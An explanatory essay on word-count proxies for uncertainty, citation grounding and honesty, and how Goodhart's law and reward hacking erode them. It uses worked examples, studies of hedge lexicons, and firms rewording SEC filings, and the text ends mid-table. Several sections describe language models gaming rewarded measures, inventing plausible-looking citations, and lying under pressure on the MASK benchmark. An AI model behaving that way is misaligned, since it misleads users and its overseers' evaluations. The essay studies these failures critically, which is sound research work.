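# Lexical proxies for uncertainty, grounding and honesty, and what optimization does to them

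## What are lexical proxies, and what do they stand in for?

A lexical proxy is a count of surface items in a text that stands in for a quality that is harder to measure. Researchers count words like "may" and "probably" to estimate how uncertain a text is, citations to estimate how well sources support it, names and numbers to estimate how specific it is, and categories of words to estimate whether its author is telling the truth. They use these counts on human writing, such as scientific abstracts and company reports, and on the output of language models.

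Counting is popular mainly because a program can score a very large collection of documents for almost nothing, with the same result on every run and no access to the facts. A program can count citations from the text alone, but somebody has to get hold of a cited paper and read it to find out whether it supports a claim. Naboulsi (2026) points out in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* that an evaluator who does not look a reference up cannot tell an invented one from a real one, and that looking references up costs enough that most pipelines for training and testing models skip it.

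*How we do things with words* (2019), a guide to analysing text as social data, distinguishes reliability (a tool gives consistent results) from validity (the tool measures what it is supposed to measure). A word count is about as reliable as a measurement can be, so the difficulty is all in its validity. It has to be valid both on ordinary prose and on prose shaped to score well, and it can do respectably on the first but fail badly on the second.

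A hedge, or weakener, is a word or phrase that weakens commitment to a claim ("may", "probably"). A booster, or strengthener, strengthens it ("certainly"). An epistemic marker is any hedge or booster, since both signal how sure the writer is. Usage varies, though, and Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, define the term by caution and indecision only. A lexicon is a fixed list of words and phrases that a program matches against a text.

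### Four qualities that are easy to confuse

People who count hedges or citations often confuse four things: the uncertainty a text expresses, the uncertainty its author has, the grounding of its claims, and the author's honesty. Grounding means that the sources for the claims exist and contain what the text attributes to them. Honesty here means that the author believes what the text asserts. An example about a museum shows how the four differ.

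Suppose a writer is 80% sure that a museum is open on Mondays. She can write "The museum is open on Mondays" or "The museum is probably open on Mondays". The two sentences differ only in how much uncertainty they express. Her belief and her sources are the same, and she believes what she writes in either case.

The same sentence with "probably" can reflect different states of mind. One writer may use it when he is 60% sure, and another when he is 95% sure, because he hedges everything. Both are sincere. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) calls habitual or decorative hesitancy "performed", and notes that earlier work on models did not separate it from real marking of doubt. A word count can hardly separate them, since the words are the same.

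The claim "The museum's website lists Monday opening hours" is grounded if the page exists and lists them. If the writer has mixed up two museums, the claim isn't grounded, even though he is just as sure and sincere.

Honesty can also vary while uncertainty and grounding stay the same. Two people with no source each write, "The museum is probably open on Mondays." One is 80% sure that it is open. The other is 80% sure that it is closed and wants a rival to waste a trip. They are equally uncertain, but the second person is lying.

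None of the four is the same as being right. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measure honesty and accuracy separately. They ask a model a neutral question to establish what it believes, then put it in a situation that rewards saying something else, such as drafting a public statement for a client. If the pressured statement contradicts the belief, the model has lied. Accuracy depends on whether the belief is true, so a model can be accurate and dishonest, or honest and wrong. Across 27 models of that period, more training compute correlated with higher accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty (−0.60), so using accuracy as a proxy for honesty would have given the wrong direction for the trend.

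When the author is a language model, its uncertainty also has to be measured by a proxy. Liu and Cohan ask the model the same question several more times and use the share of new answers that don't contradict the original sentence as its confidence. If one new answer in ten contradicts the sentence, the confidence is 0.9. This measures consistency, so a model that repeats the same mistake every time gets a high confidence score.

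### The arithmetic, on an invented answer

The general formula is the number of matches divided by the number of words, often multiplied by 1,000 for readability. Some researchers subtract one list's count from another's. *Who Saw It Coming?* (Stevanović, 2026), a study of the failure to forecast the 2021 surge in US inflation, scored the reasons two chatbots gave for their forecasts as hedges minus certainty words, per 1,000 words. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) instead subtracted uncertainty markers from confidence markers and reported the result per 100 words.

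Here is an answer of exactly 60 words to the question of why a bridge in an imaginary town is closed:

> The Tarn Street bridge in Oldmere closed in March because two of its steel hangers had cracked. The county inspector measured both cracks and found them growing (Okafor 2024). Repairs will probably take until autumn. Road salt may have caused the cracks by weakening the steel, but nobody has tested this yet. Drivers should use the old ford road.

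We assume that everything in the answer is true and that Okafor's inspection report exists. Using a short hedge list (may, might, could, perhaps, possibly, probably), the answer has two hedges, "probably" and "may", so its hedge density is 2 ÷ 60 × 1,000 = 33.3. It has one citation, so its citation density is 1 ÷ 60 × 1,000 = 16.7. Named-entity density is the number of recognized names of people, places, organizations and similar items, divided by the number of words or tokens (the word-pieces that models process). Excluding dates, the answer has three names (the Tarn Street bridge, Oldmere and Okafor), so its named-entity density is 3 ÷ 60 × 1,000 = 50.0. Okafor counts as both a citation and a name.

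The hedge score doesn't count the most informative statements of doubt, that the cause is "less clear" and that nobody has tested the steel. Which words count as hedges also depends on the list. Stevanović's list includes "but" and omits "probably", so it counts a different pair of words here but gives the same score, 33.3.

Now a rewrite, again of 60 words:

> The Tarn Street bridge in Oldmere may have closed in March, possibly because of cracks (Okafor 2024; Lindqvist 2021). Engineers at the Vell Institute in Zurich have studied salt, which might weaken steel (Haldane 2019). Bridges in Norway, Ohio and Japan might face similar problems. Repairs will probably take some time. Drivers may wish to contact Oldmere Town Council.

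| Per 1,000 words | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 33.3 (2 matches) | 116.7 (7 matches) |
| Citations | 16.7 (1 match) | 50.0 (3 matches) |
| Named entities | 50.0 (3 matches) | 183.3 (11 matches) |

Every score has at least tripled, but the answer is worse in nearly every way that matters to a driver. It no longer includes the repair date or the detour. It makes the closure, a plain fact, sound doubtful, and it no longer mentions the real uncertainty, which is that the steel is untested. If Lindqvist 2021 and Haldane 2019 do not exist, they are fabricated citations, references to works that nobody wrote, yet they count as much toward the score as Okafor's report. Claim density, the number of separately checkable factual claims in a text or conversation, might not reveal the problem either, because a useless sentence like "Engineers at the Vell Institute in Zurich have studied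 salt" still counts as a checkable claim.

### Three ways to check a proxy

Construct validity is how well a measure captures the quality it is meant to capture. *Evaluating the Construct Validity of Text Embeddings with Application to Survey Questions* (2022) divides it into four parts: whether the measure covers the quality's content, agrees with other measures of it, stays distinct from measures of other things, and predicts what it should. For lexical proxies, most of the practical evidence comes from three kinds of comparison.

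One way to test a count of hedges is to check whether it rises and falls with readers' ratings of how certain each sentence sounds. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), for example, five people rated sentences from 0 to 100, and gave "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021" between 45 and 65. Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, found a correlation of 0.55 between the number of hedges in a scientific finding and its rated certainty, where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect one. Squaring the correlation shows that the number of hedges accounts for about 30% of the variation in the ratings.

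Lists can do much worse when texts are short. In *Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social Media Text* (2026), which concerns psychological traits rather than hedging, the dictionary method could score only 52 of 536 texts and correlated with human judgment at 0.16. A method that used the same words but compared meanings numerically scored every text and reached 0.85.

A proxy can also be checked against the facts. For citations, this means looking up whether each work exists and supports the claim. For epistemic markers, it means measuring calibration, the agreement between expressed confidence and the share of claims that are correct. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) sorted one model's answers by the marker each contained and found that accuracy rose with expressed confidence, as one would hope. Answers with "I am confident" or "certainly" were right 79.9% of the time, those with "I believe"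 or "likely" 41.7%, and those with "not sure" or "possibly" 28.3%.

A common summary of such results is the AUC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case (here, a correct answer) above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing would give 0.5. The AUC calculated from those figures is about 0.70, but it covers only the answers with a marker, and 67% of the model's answers had none.

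This comparison is independent of the one with readers. A hedge count could match readers' impressions perfectly and still be useless as a guide to the truth if the writer judges their own knowledge poorly.

The last check is whether a marker means the same thing in different kinds of text. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) used a language model to look for hedges and boosters in articles from many journals. Hedges were nearly universal in most fields but less common in *Electronics* and in *Fractal and Fractional*, perhaps because there is less to hedge about in formal mathematics. If so, a low hedge count would mean something different in a proof than in a sociology article. Models' own use of markers also varies from one set of questions to another. Liu and Cohan calculated the average confidence that goes with each marker on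 one set, then tested how well it predicted the model's confidence on other questions. For OpenAI's GPT-5, on a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.11 on new questions from the same set and 0.26 on questions from other sets.

### A hedge counter at work in November 2026

Researchers still count words despite all this. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) applies a lexicon of 536 terms to clinical notes drafted by an AI system. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) counts uncertainty markers in the reasoning that models write before they answer. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of users' protests over the loss of a chatbot, checked its lexicons against human coders and called them "coarse but interpretable", a description that seems to fit lexical proxies in general.

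*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) contains the clearest recent case. It presents a method for finding patterns in a model's behaviour while limiting the share of false alarms, and one of its test tasks looks for overconfidence. An AI agent picks a contested topic, writes questions about it (such as "Do seed oils cause inflammation?") and sends them to a second model. A program named count_hedges then scores each answer 1 if it contains no hedging marker and 0 otherwise. The agent tests whether more than 33% of answers score 1, on the reasoning that a well-calibrated model should hedge on contested topics at least 67% of the time.

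This is a crude measure of overconfidence. A single "may" anywhere in a long answer is enough for a 0, while "Historians disagree, and the evidence is thin" gets a 1 unless one of those words is on the list. Madras and colleagues retest each discovered pattern on 100 new questions, but if the same counter scores the new answers, a successful repeat is evidence of reliability but not validity. Their paper is about statistical error control, for which a measurement that a program can repeat exactly may be enough. The measure would become a problem if someone assumed the model was overconfident on the resulting list of topics and trained it to score better on them.

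### How training could reward a count

A language model is first trained to predict how text continues. Developers then train this base model further, which is called post-training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes its three main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates good example answers. In preference optimization, it learns from pairs of its own answers, each labeled to show which is better. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score.

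A reward model predicts which answers people prefer. Developers fit it to human choices and then use its score in training, because asking a person about every answer would be too slow. It scores only the text and can't directly check whether an answer is true or its sources are real, so any surface feature that correlated with people's choices can raise the score.

That makes reward hacking possible, where a model scores higher on the rewarded measure while doing worse on what it stands for. One remedy is to replace the learned judge with a program. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes how a program can match a mathematical answer or run a piece of code, which removes a component that a model could game. No comparable program exists for checking whether a paragraph expresses uncertainty honestly. For open-ended writing, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains,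 developers have turned to rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that another language model scores one by one. The reward is then only as good as that model's judgment. A criterion such as "cites its sources" or "acknowledges uncertainty" can easily become a lexical proxy again if the judge looks for the words without checking what they stand for.

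## Why can a valid measure stop working once writers or models aim for it?

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it to control things. This is Goodhart's law, now usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Lexical proxies depend on such regularities. For example, text with more citations tends to be better supported because of people's usual citing habits, but rewarding citations can change those habits.

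### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together. In their terms, the goal is the quality somebody wants, and the metric is what they measure.

In regressional Goodhart, the metric is the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high metric also selects for noise. Suppose an editor picks the ten most heavily hedged manuscripts out of 200, hoping to find careful authors. Some will be careful, but others will just write "may" out of habit. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to drafting basketball players on height alone. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact metric.

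Extremal Goodhart happens when selection pushes texts outside the range in which the measure was seen to track its target. A 300-word answer with three citations is probably better supported than one with none, but sixty citations would leave little room for an answer. The rule "more citations, better support" may have been a rough approximation that only worked for small numbers, or the process that produces the text may change at the extreme. *Embedded Agency* notes that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than the regressional kind because behaviour changes sharply.

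Causal Goodhart comes from intervening. Careful writers check their facts, and checking produces both accurate claims and citations. If an editor then orders every writer to add three citations, the count goes up without any extra checking. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who changes students' grades, which teaches them nothing. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar problem with the length of answers. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so a reward model can learn to score length, and selecting on its score then yields longer answers that are no better. (Manheim and Garrabrant would not call this causal unless somebody intervened, since they treat selection separately.)

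Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant tell the story, possibly a legend, of British officials in colonial India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. A freelancer paid per source has the same incentive to pad the reference list. An adversary can also exploit a measure without being offered payment. If a search engine ranked pages with many references higher, a seller of quack remedies could fill his pages with references to attract customers.

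### Selection: an illustrative calculation

The size of the regressional Goodhart effect depends on the correlation, r, between the proxy and the quality. Suppose both are scaled so that the average text scores 0 and one unit is one standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. Suppose also that they are jointly normal, which means that both follow bell curves and expected quality rises in a straight line with the proxy. Texts with a proxy score of p then have an expected quality of r × p.

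If r = 0.55, the size of the correlation that Pei and Jurgens found between hedge counts and readers' ratings of certainty, texts that score 2 standard deviations above average on the proxy are expected to be 2 × 0.55 = 1.1 above average on quality. Their quality varies around that value with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.55²), or about 0.84. Around 9% are worse than the average text, and only about 14% are at least as far above average on quality as they are on the proxy.

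Selection still helps despite this shortfall, because in this model a higher proxy score always means higher expected quality, as long as r is positive. Someone who knows r can also correct for the shortfall in advance, which is why *Embedded Agency* describes regressional Goodhart as seemingly the easiest form to beat. However, the correction only improves the forecast of quality, since applying the same discount to every text doesn't change which texts rank highest.

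This conclusion depends quite heavily on the assumption of bell curves. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the gap between the measure and the goal, meaning how often very large gaps occur. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful, and long tails make the harmful case more likely. Counts of surface items may well have long tails, since little limits how high they can go. Perhaps one answer in ten thousand is a page of pasted references. That page would have more citations than any sensible answer, so choosing the highest-scoring of ten thousand answers would select it.

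### Substitution: a second illustrative calculation

Selection only sorts texts that already exist, whereas a reward can change how writers produce them. Suppose that each citation earns 3 points, and that we deduct points for the writer's effort: 2 for finding a real source that supports the claim and 0.1 for inventing one. The writer nets 1 point from the real source and 2.9 from the invented one. Raising the reward to 6 points per citation makes these 4 and 5.9, so inventing is still better by 1.9, because a reward that only counts citations rises equally for both.

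When citations aren't rewarded, few writers have much reason to invent sources, and they mostly cite works they have read, so the citation count can serve as a proxy for grounding. A reward for citations gives writers a reason to cite works they haven't read or to invent them, so a higher count may no longer indicate better grounding.

Checking citations makes inventing them less rewarding. Suppose somebody looks up a share c of the citations, and a writer caught inventing one loses the 3 points plus a penalty of 3 more. Inventing then earns 2.9 − 6c on average, which drops below the net gain of 1 from honest citation once c exceeds about 32%. Without the penalty, the threshold is about 63%. Naboulsi observes that most pipelines for training and testing models skip the look-up, so for them c is zero.

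Language models don't get tired, so difficulty for them means roughly how seldom an attempt succeeds. Finding a real supporting source may take several good searches, and a model without a search tool has to recall the reference exactly. Writing a plausible-looking reference usually takes one attempt. Training therefore rewards writing plausible-looking references more often than finding real sources, and language models do invent references.

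### When is a proxy safe to optimize?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines reward hacking by comparing how a proxy reward and the true reward rank policies. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation; for a language model, the actions are the possible next tokens. Two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Otherwise they are unhackable, and raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward.

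In one example, a robot should clean three rooms, each worth one point. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot can only clean a room or leave it uncleaned. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both other rooms.

Their main result concerns stochastic policies, which can choose actions at random. According to the abstract, two reward functions can be unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies only if one is constant, meaning that it gives every policy the same value. The full theorem also allows pairs that rank all policies identically, but such a proxy is as good as the true reward for choosing between policies.

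A proxy can rank answers in the same order as quality and still favor a worse model. Suppose a model can give three answers to a question. Answer A has 3 citations and a quality of 10, B has 2 citations and a quality of 9, and C has no citations and a quality of 0. Both measures rank the answers in the same order. But a model that gives A three-quarters of the time and C otherwise averages 2.25 citations and a quality of 7.5, while a model that always gives B averages 2 citations and a quality of 9. To rule out such cases, the proxy must rank answers in the same order as quality, and its differences between answers must be proportional to their differences in quality.

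The theorem doesn't apply to finite sets of policies. For these, Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward function has some unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it, provided the policies don't all behave identically. In the example, a model that must always give the same answer can't be hacked through citations. But restricting the policies only helps if few enough remain. The impossibility still holds for the set of all policies that score close to the best on the proxy, and for the set of all nearly deterministic policies.

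The theorem also doesn't account for how far the proxy is optimized. It shows that the proxy ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, but not how likely training is to move from the better policy to the worse one, or how much quality would be lost. Even a tiny reversal makes a proxy hackable. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and write that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. Mild optimization of such a proxy may therefore be sensible, and they list limiting optimization as one way to prevent reward hacking. They also cite an experiment by Pan and co-authors in which optimizing hand-built proxies led to hacking in 5 of 9 settings. That is enough to take the problem seriously, but the settings were chosen to study hacking, so the result can't provide a general rate.

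### Four kinds of pressure

So it matters a great deal how hard somebody pushes on a proxy, and by what means.

Picking the best of several outputs is usually the gentlest method, because the model stays the same and might have written any of the candidates anyway. Under the bell-curve assumption used above, the winner's proxy score averages 2 standard deviations above the mean with about 27 drafts and 3.2 with 1,000. With r = 0.55, expected quality rises only from 1.1 to about 1.8. The main danger is that the winner from a very large pool will be a highly unusual answer. *Embedded Agency* argues more generally that typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart and that optimizing too hard leads away from the typical.

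A prompt affects every answer at once. If a user writes "cite at least five sources" and the model puts exactly five in each answer, the count no longer distinguishes good answers from bad ones, even if all the sources are real. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the instruction sets the metric directly. It gives the model no new knowledge, so if only two good sources were available for an answer, there are still only two. The effect is easy to undo by deleting the instruction. A user can also ask for the quality itself ("say which claims you are unsure of"), and then the result depends on whether the model can identify those claims.

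Training can go much further, and its effects persist in later conversations where nobody has asked for hedges or citations. Nobody has to think of the shortcut, because it can arise by chance as the model's answers vary. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together for a while, then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising. A proxy that passed its tests early in training may therefore fail later. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warned in 2022 that its results might no longer hold once models were capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. That warning is more relevant now because models have become far more capable.

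Human authors adapt more slowly than models, but they can read the word list, find out who uses it and decide what they want from those people. They also face costs that a word count doesn't measure, such as lawsuits. Company reports provide large-scale evidence of this.

### Company reports after the publication of a word list

Companies listed in the United States file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which posts them online. Many investors use programs to read the reports and, among other things, estimate their tone by counting negative words. For years researchers and investors relied on the Harvard General Inquirer, a general psychological dictionary. In 2011 Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published word lists made for finance, after finding that almost three-quarters of the Harvard dictionary's negative words, such as "liability", are not usually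 negative in a financial report. Their lists became the leading lexicon for estimating the tone of these reports.

*How to Talk When a Machine is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020; final article in *The Review of Financial Studies*, 2023) examined whether firms changed their wording as a result. It used a difference-in-differences design, comparing how wording changed from before to after 2011 at firms with many machine readers with how it changed at firms with few.

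Cao and colleagues estimated machine readership from the regulator's download logs. They classified an internet address as a machine if it belonged to a known web crawler or downloaded the filings of more than 50 firms in one day. Machine downloads grew from about 361,000 in 2003 to 165 million in 2016, or from 39% to 78% of all downloads. Half of the ten heaviest machine downloaders they could identify were quantitative hedge funds, which trade by algorithm. They based each filing's expected readership on downloads of the same firm's filings over the previous four quarters.

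The wording analysis covers about 158,500 filings from 2004 to 2016, excluding 2011. It controls for factors such as firm size, profitability and stock returns, and some versions compare each firm only with itself. The Harvard list provides a further check, because a firm that simply had better news to report would probably use fewer negative words of both kinds.

After 2011, firms with more machine readers cut back on the new list's negative words. An increase of one standard deviation in machine downloads was associated with an additional drop of 0.9 to 1.1 of these words per 1,000, compared with an average of 16.3. Negative words on the Harvard list showed no such drop, and in the within-firm comparison they became slightly more common. Cao and colleagues interpret this as substitution. Their sentence about it reverses the two lists, but the coefficients suggest that firms replaced words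 on the new list with negative words from the Harvard list. Among words classed as negative only on the new list, the ten with the largest percentage declines, including "misstatement", "declined" and "alleged", fell by 10% to 35%.

The same thing happened to epistemic markers. Loughran and McDonald had found that the stock market responds less well to filings with more words from any of three of their lists: uncertainty words ("approximate"), weak modal words ("possibly", "could") and strong modal words ("always", "must"). After 2011, all three kinds became rarer in filings with more expected machine readers. The coefficients in Cao and colleagues' September 2022 slides imply a drop of 0.5 to 0.6 weak modal words per 1,000 for one standard deviation more machine downloads, about a tenth of the average of 5.2. A count of hedges would therefore have suggested that these firms were growing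 more certain relative to others, but it is more likely that their writers knew software might be counting hedges.

All firms used fewer negative words over the period, so the wording may have been changing anyway. But a shared decline would not explain why the groups with the most and the fewest machine downloads moved together until 2011 and separated only afterwards. The 2011 starting point is somewhat imprecise because Loughran and McDonald's article had circulated as a working paper since 2009, but firms that adapted early would probably make the measured change smaller.

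The financial crisis is harder to rule out as an explanation. After 2010 firms may have had fewer bad events to report, and "restructuring" and "restatement" are among the words that declined most. Cao and colleagues controlled for restructurings, restatements and forced CEO departures, and the result held. Other kinds of bad news could still have declined faster at firms whose filings are heavily downloaded, which tend to be large and actively traded. But Harvard words did not drop, which counts against this explanation because better news should have reduced them too.

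Two further comparisons fit the idea that firms weigh the benefits of avoiding the listed words against the drawbacks. Firms about to raise a lot of outside money avoided the words more than others did, and firms in industries with a high risk of lawsuits avoided them less. The study can't show what firms intended, but there is some anecdotal evidence of intent. Luke Ellis, then chief executive of the investment firm Man Group, took coaching to avoid words and phrases that trading algorithms might pick up.

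Firms also adapted to a more sophisticated measure. In 2018 Google released BERT, a language model that accounts for word order and context. Cao and colleagues used a finance version of it to classify whole sentences, and found that firms whose investors had more AI capability reduced their share of negative sentences after 2018. This result is less secure than the one about word lists. The download logs ended in 2017, so Cao and colleagues inferred readership from investors' job advertisements and from the supply of technical workers near investors' headquarters. Their data also covered only one year after the release, 2019.

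The evidence that the word count became less useful is weaker than the evidence that firms changed their writing. Cao and colleagues mention in a footnote that negative words on the 2011 list predicted stock returns less well after that year. They point out that this often happens to published trading signals, even ones that companies cannot influence, because investors start to trade on them. The decline fits Goodhart's law, but the predictions would probably have weakened somewhat even if no company had changed its writing.

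## How are hedges counted, and do the counts match the uncertainty readers perceive?

Linguists were the first to take an interest in hedges. In *Hedges* (1973), George Lakoff objected to logicians' habit of treating every sentence as simply true or false. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, and English speakers can mark such differences with expressions like "sort of", "technically" and "strictly speaking", which Lakoff called hedges. Someone who writes that a penguin is "sort of a bird" may know a lot about penguins, so hedges in this original sense are signs of fuzzy categories and not necessarily of doubt.

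The linguist Ken Hyland studies how academic writers address their readers, including how firmly they commit to a claim. Pei and Jurgens later took the hedge words from his 2005 book *Metadiscourse* and tested them against the uncertainty readers perceived.

A list of hedge words doesn't show which part of a sentence a hedge applies to. In "The drug lowers blood pressure and may prevent strokes", the word "may" weakens only the second claim. Researchers therefore collected sentences and marked by hand each uncertainty cue and its scope (the words it applies to). *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* (Farkas, Vincze and colleagues, 2010) describes a competition to build programs to find both. The teams worked on biology papers and on Wikipedia, whose editors use the term "weasel words" for vague phrases like "some people say".

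Psychologist James Pennebaker and colleagues wrote Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) to learn about people from their everyday language. The program reports what share of a text's words fall into categories such as "tentative" and "certainty". Researchers have also used its categories to look for signs of lying.

In *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?* (2011), Loughran and McDonald linked their finance word lists to outcomes such as trading volume, return volatility and fraud. TStat's *What Is Sentiment Analysis?* describes their uncertainty list as an attempt to measure imprecision in general. One version has 297 words, including "may" and "probably" but also "volatility". "Volatility halved in March" is a confident sentence about an uncertain subject. An investor looking for unpredictable firms may want to count the word, but someone measuring hedging would not. The list also changes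 over time. In SRAF's *Loughran-McDonald Master Dictionary w/ Sentiment Word Lists*, the official online version, a minus sign before a year means the editors removed the word from that category that year. Two studies that both use "the Loughran-McDonald list" may therefore count different words.

### How a program counts hedges

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva published unusually complete rules. They asked four language models to judge who was at fault in 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum, and measured how confident the models' explanations sounded. Their list has 12 hedges, such as "perhaps" and "unclear", and 7 boosters, such as "obviously". The count works like this:

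1. The program removes the verdict from the start of the explanation, ignores capital letters and counts the words by splitting the text at spaces. It skips explanations of fewer than 20 words, in which a single match would change the score by more than 5 points.
2. It looks for whole words only. Otherwise "may" would also match inside "maybe" and "dismay".
3. An asterisk is a wildcard for any ending. The entry "seem\*" covers "seems", "seemed" and "seemingly". The entry "appear\*" works the same way, so it also covers "appearance", which usually has nothing to do with doubt.
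4. The program ignores a match if "not", "no", "n't", "never", "neither" or "nor" is among the three words before it. This stops "not clearly" from counting as confidence. It also throws out the perfectly good hedge in "He had no money and probably panicked".
5. It subtracts the number of hedges from the number of boosters, divides by the number of words and multiplies by 100. A negative score means that hedges outnumber boosters.

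Hedges of several words are harder to count. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's list contains none of the words in "I'm not entirely sure, but", and they acknowledge that they capture such constructions only in part. The list Stevanović used to analyse inflation forecasts includes phrases such as "hard to say" and "difficult to predict", but a literal match depends on the exact wording. For example, the list's "remain to be seen" would not match the more usual "it remains to be seen".

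Stevanović's net uncertainty score has the opposite sign. It is the number of hedges minus the number of certainty words, per 1,000 words, so a positive score means that hedges outnumber certainty words. The word lists are also much broader, with 21 hedging terms, including "if", "but", "whether", "scenario" and "question", and 11 certainty terms.

The two lists give quite different results for this invented forecast of 25 words:

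> Inflation will probably peak in May, but the question is whether wages follow. If they do, prices could keep rising. Energy is clearly the cause.

| | Stevanović's list | Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's list |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges | may, but, question, whether, if, could (6) | probably, may, could (3) |
| Boosters | clearly (1) | clearly (1) |
| Hedges minus boosters, per 1,000 words | 200 | 80 |

Both methods ignore capitalization, so both would count the month of May as a hedge. This hardly matters in moral judgments, but Stevanović's texts explain month-by-month forecasts, which are bound to mention May.

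Small errors like this can affect the results. Stevanović told the two chatbots to forecast either as an experienced economist who remembered the 1970s or as a young one who did not. With data up to the spring and summer of 2021, the young economist's explanations averaged about 22 on net uncertainty, and the experienced one's about 16 or 17. In a ChatGPT explanation of average length (395 words), that gap amounts to about two matches. Each average covers only about ten texts. The young economist may have sounded less certain, but a few extra uses of "but" or "May" could also produce that gap.

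### Hedges without doubt, and doubt without hedges

Even a correctly matched word may not express the writer's doubt. "Patients may eat after the scan" gives permission. "Could you send the file?" is a polite request, and "You might want to check that date" often comes from someone who is sure the date is wrong. In "Critics said the bridge might collapse, but two inspections found it sound", the critics express the doubt and the writer rejects it.

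Quotations raise the same problem. If a model quotes a Reddit user's "maybe I overreacted", the program counts "maybe" as the model's hedge, although it was the user who expressed doubt. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva left quotations in because they were rare in the explanations and seemed to have little effect on the averages. Leaving them in would be riskier for newspaper articles, where quotations are common.

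A sentence can also express considerable doubt without containing a hedge. Pei and Jurgens's example is "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship", which has no word from Hyland's list. Stevanović's list would match it because it includes "whether". But broad words also produce many false matches. For example, "if" appears in "If you heat ice, it melts", which expresses almost no uncertainty.

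Whether a word should be counted as a hedge depends on how it is used in the texts being studied. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva considered adding "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" to their list of hedges, and first read 200 randomly chosen occurrences. About two-thirds were plain assertions, such as "Your reaction is reasonable". The rest were like "It's reasonable to feel upset". None was a real hedge, so the true share is very unlikely to be above about 1.5%. The three words were common in the explanations, so including them would have made many firm judgments look tentative. The same check might give a different result in another kind of text.

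Writers can also add hedges without changing the information. Stokes, Sanker and colleagues (2024), in *From Delays to Densities*, wrote two versions of a weather forecast. Both gave the most likely temperature, a range with a 50% chance and the possible extremes. The second version added "might", "could", "could potentially", "seem" and "appears". Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's list has three matches in the first version, all of them "likely", and eight in the second.

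In this case the count does match how uncertain the text seems to readers. In two pilot studies, Stokes and colleagues asked people to rank wordings from concrete to fuzzy, then used the rankings to choose five versions for an experiment. The first is a plain statement, and the next three use "might be", "might be around" and "could potentially hover somewhere around". The fifth and fuzziest repeats the fourth in italics, so a word count would not distinguish the two.

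### Comparing hedge counts with readers' ratings

The test by Pei and Jurgens is more demanding because it uses real sentences that differ in many ways at once. They took sentences reporting scientific findings, half from news stories and half from research abstracts. Most such sentences sound certain, so a random sample would have contained few hedges. They therefore selected their first 1,000 findings so that 50% had no hedge, 35% had one and 15% had two or more. Later they added findings for which an early version of their model gave uncertain predictions, findings likely to contain rarer kinds of uncertainty, and 200 picked at random.

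Pei and Jurgens recruited annotators at an American university, who had an hour of training and then four rounds of practice and discussion. At least two annotators used a six-point scale to rate how certain each of the first 1,000 findings sounded, and Pei and Jurgens averaged the ratings. Agreement was 0.67 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.41 on a similar measure in the closest earlier study. Because the annotators had proved reliable, they worked on the later findings independently. After Pei and Jurgens removed sentences that were not really findings, 1,551 findings had a certainty rating.

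Higher hedge counts were associated with lower certainty, with a correlation of 0.55. The correlation would probably be weaker in ordinary scientific text, which has fewer hedged sentences than this sample, so hedge counts vary less.

The annotators also judged six aspects of each finding separately, including its numbers, the probability of what it described and any recommendation it made. Uncertainty about a probability or a recommendation made the whole finding sound much less certain, while uncertainty about a number or amount made little difference. A plain count of hedges gives "approximately" the same weight as "possibly", even though a phrase like "approximately 250 people took part" apparently does little to make a finding sound uncertain.

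Pei and Jurgens then trained several models to predict the ratings and tested them on findings they had held back. The scores are correlations with the annotators' ratings:

| Model | All test findings | Randomly chosen findings |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, hedge words only | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Linear model, all words | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa, a general language model | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| SciBERT, a language model for scientific text | 0.63 | 0.57 |

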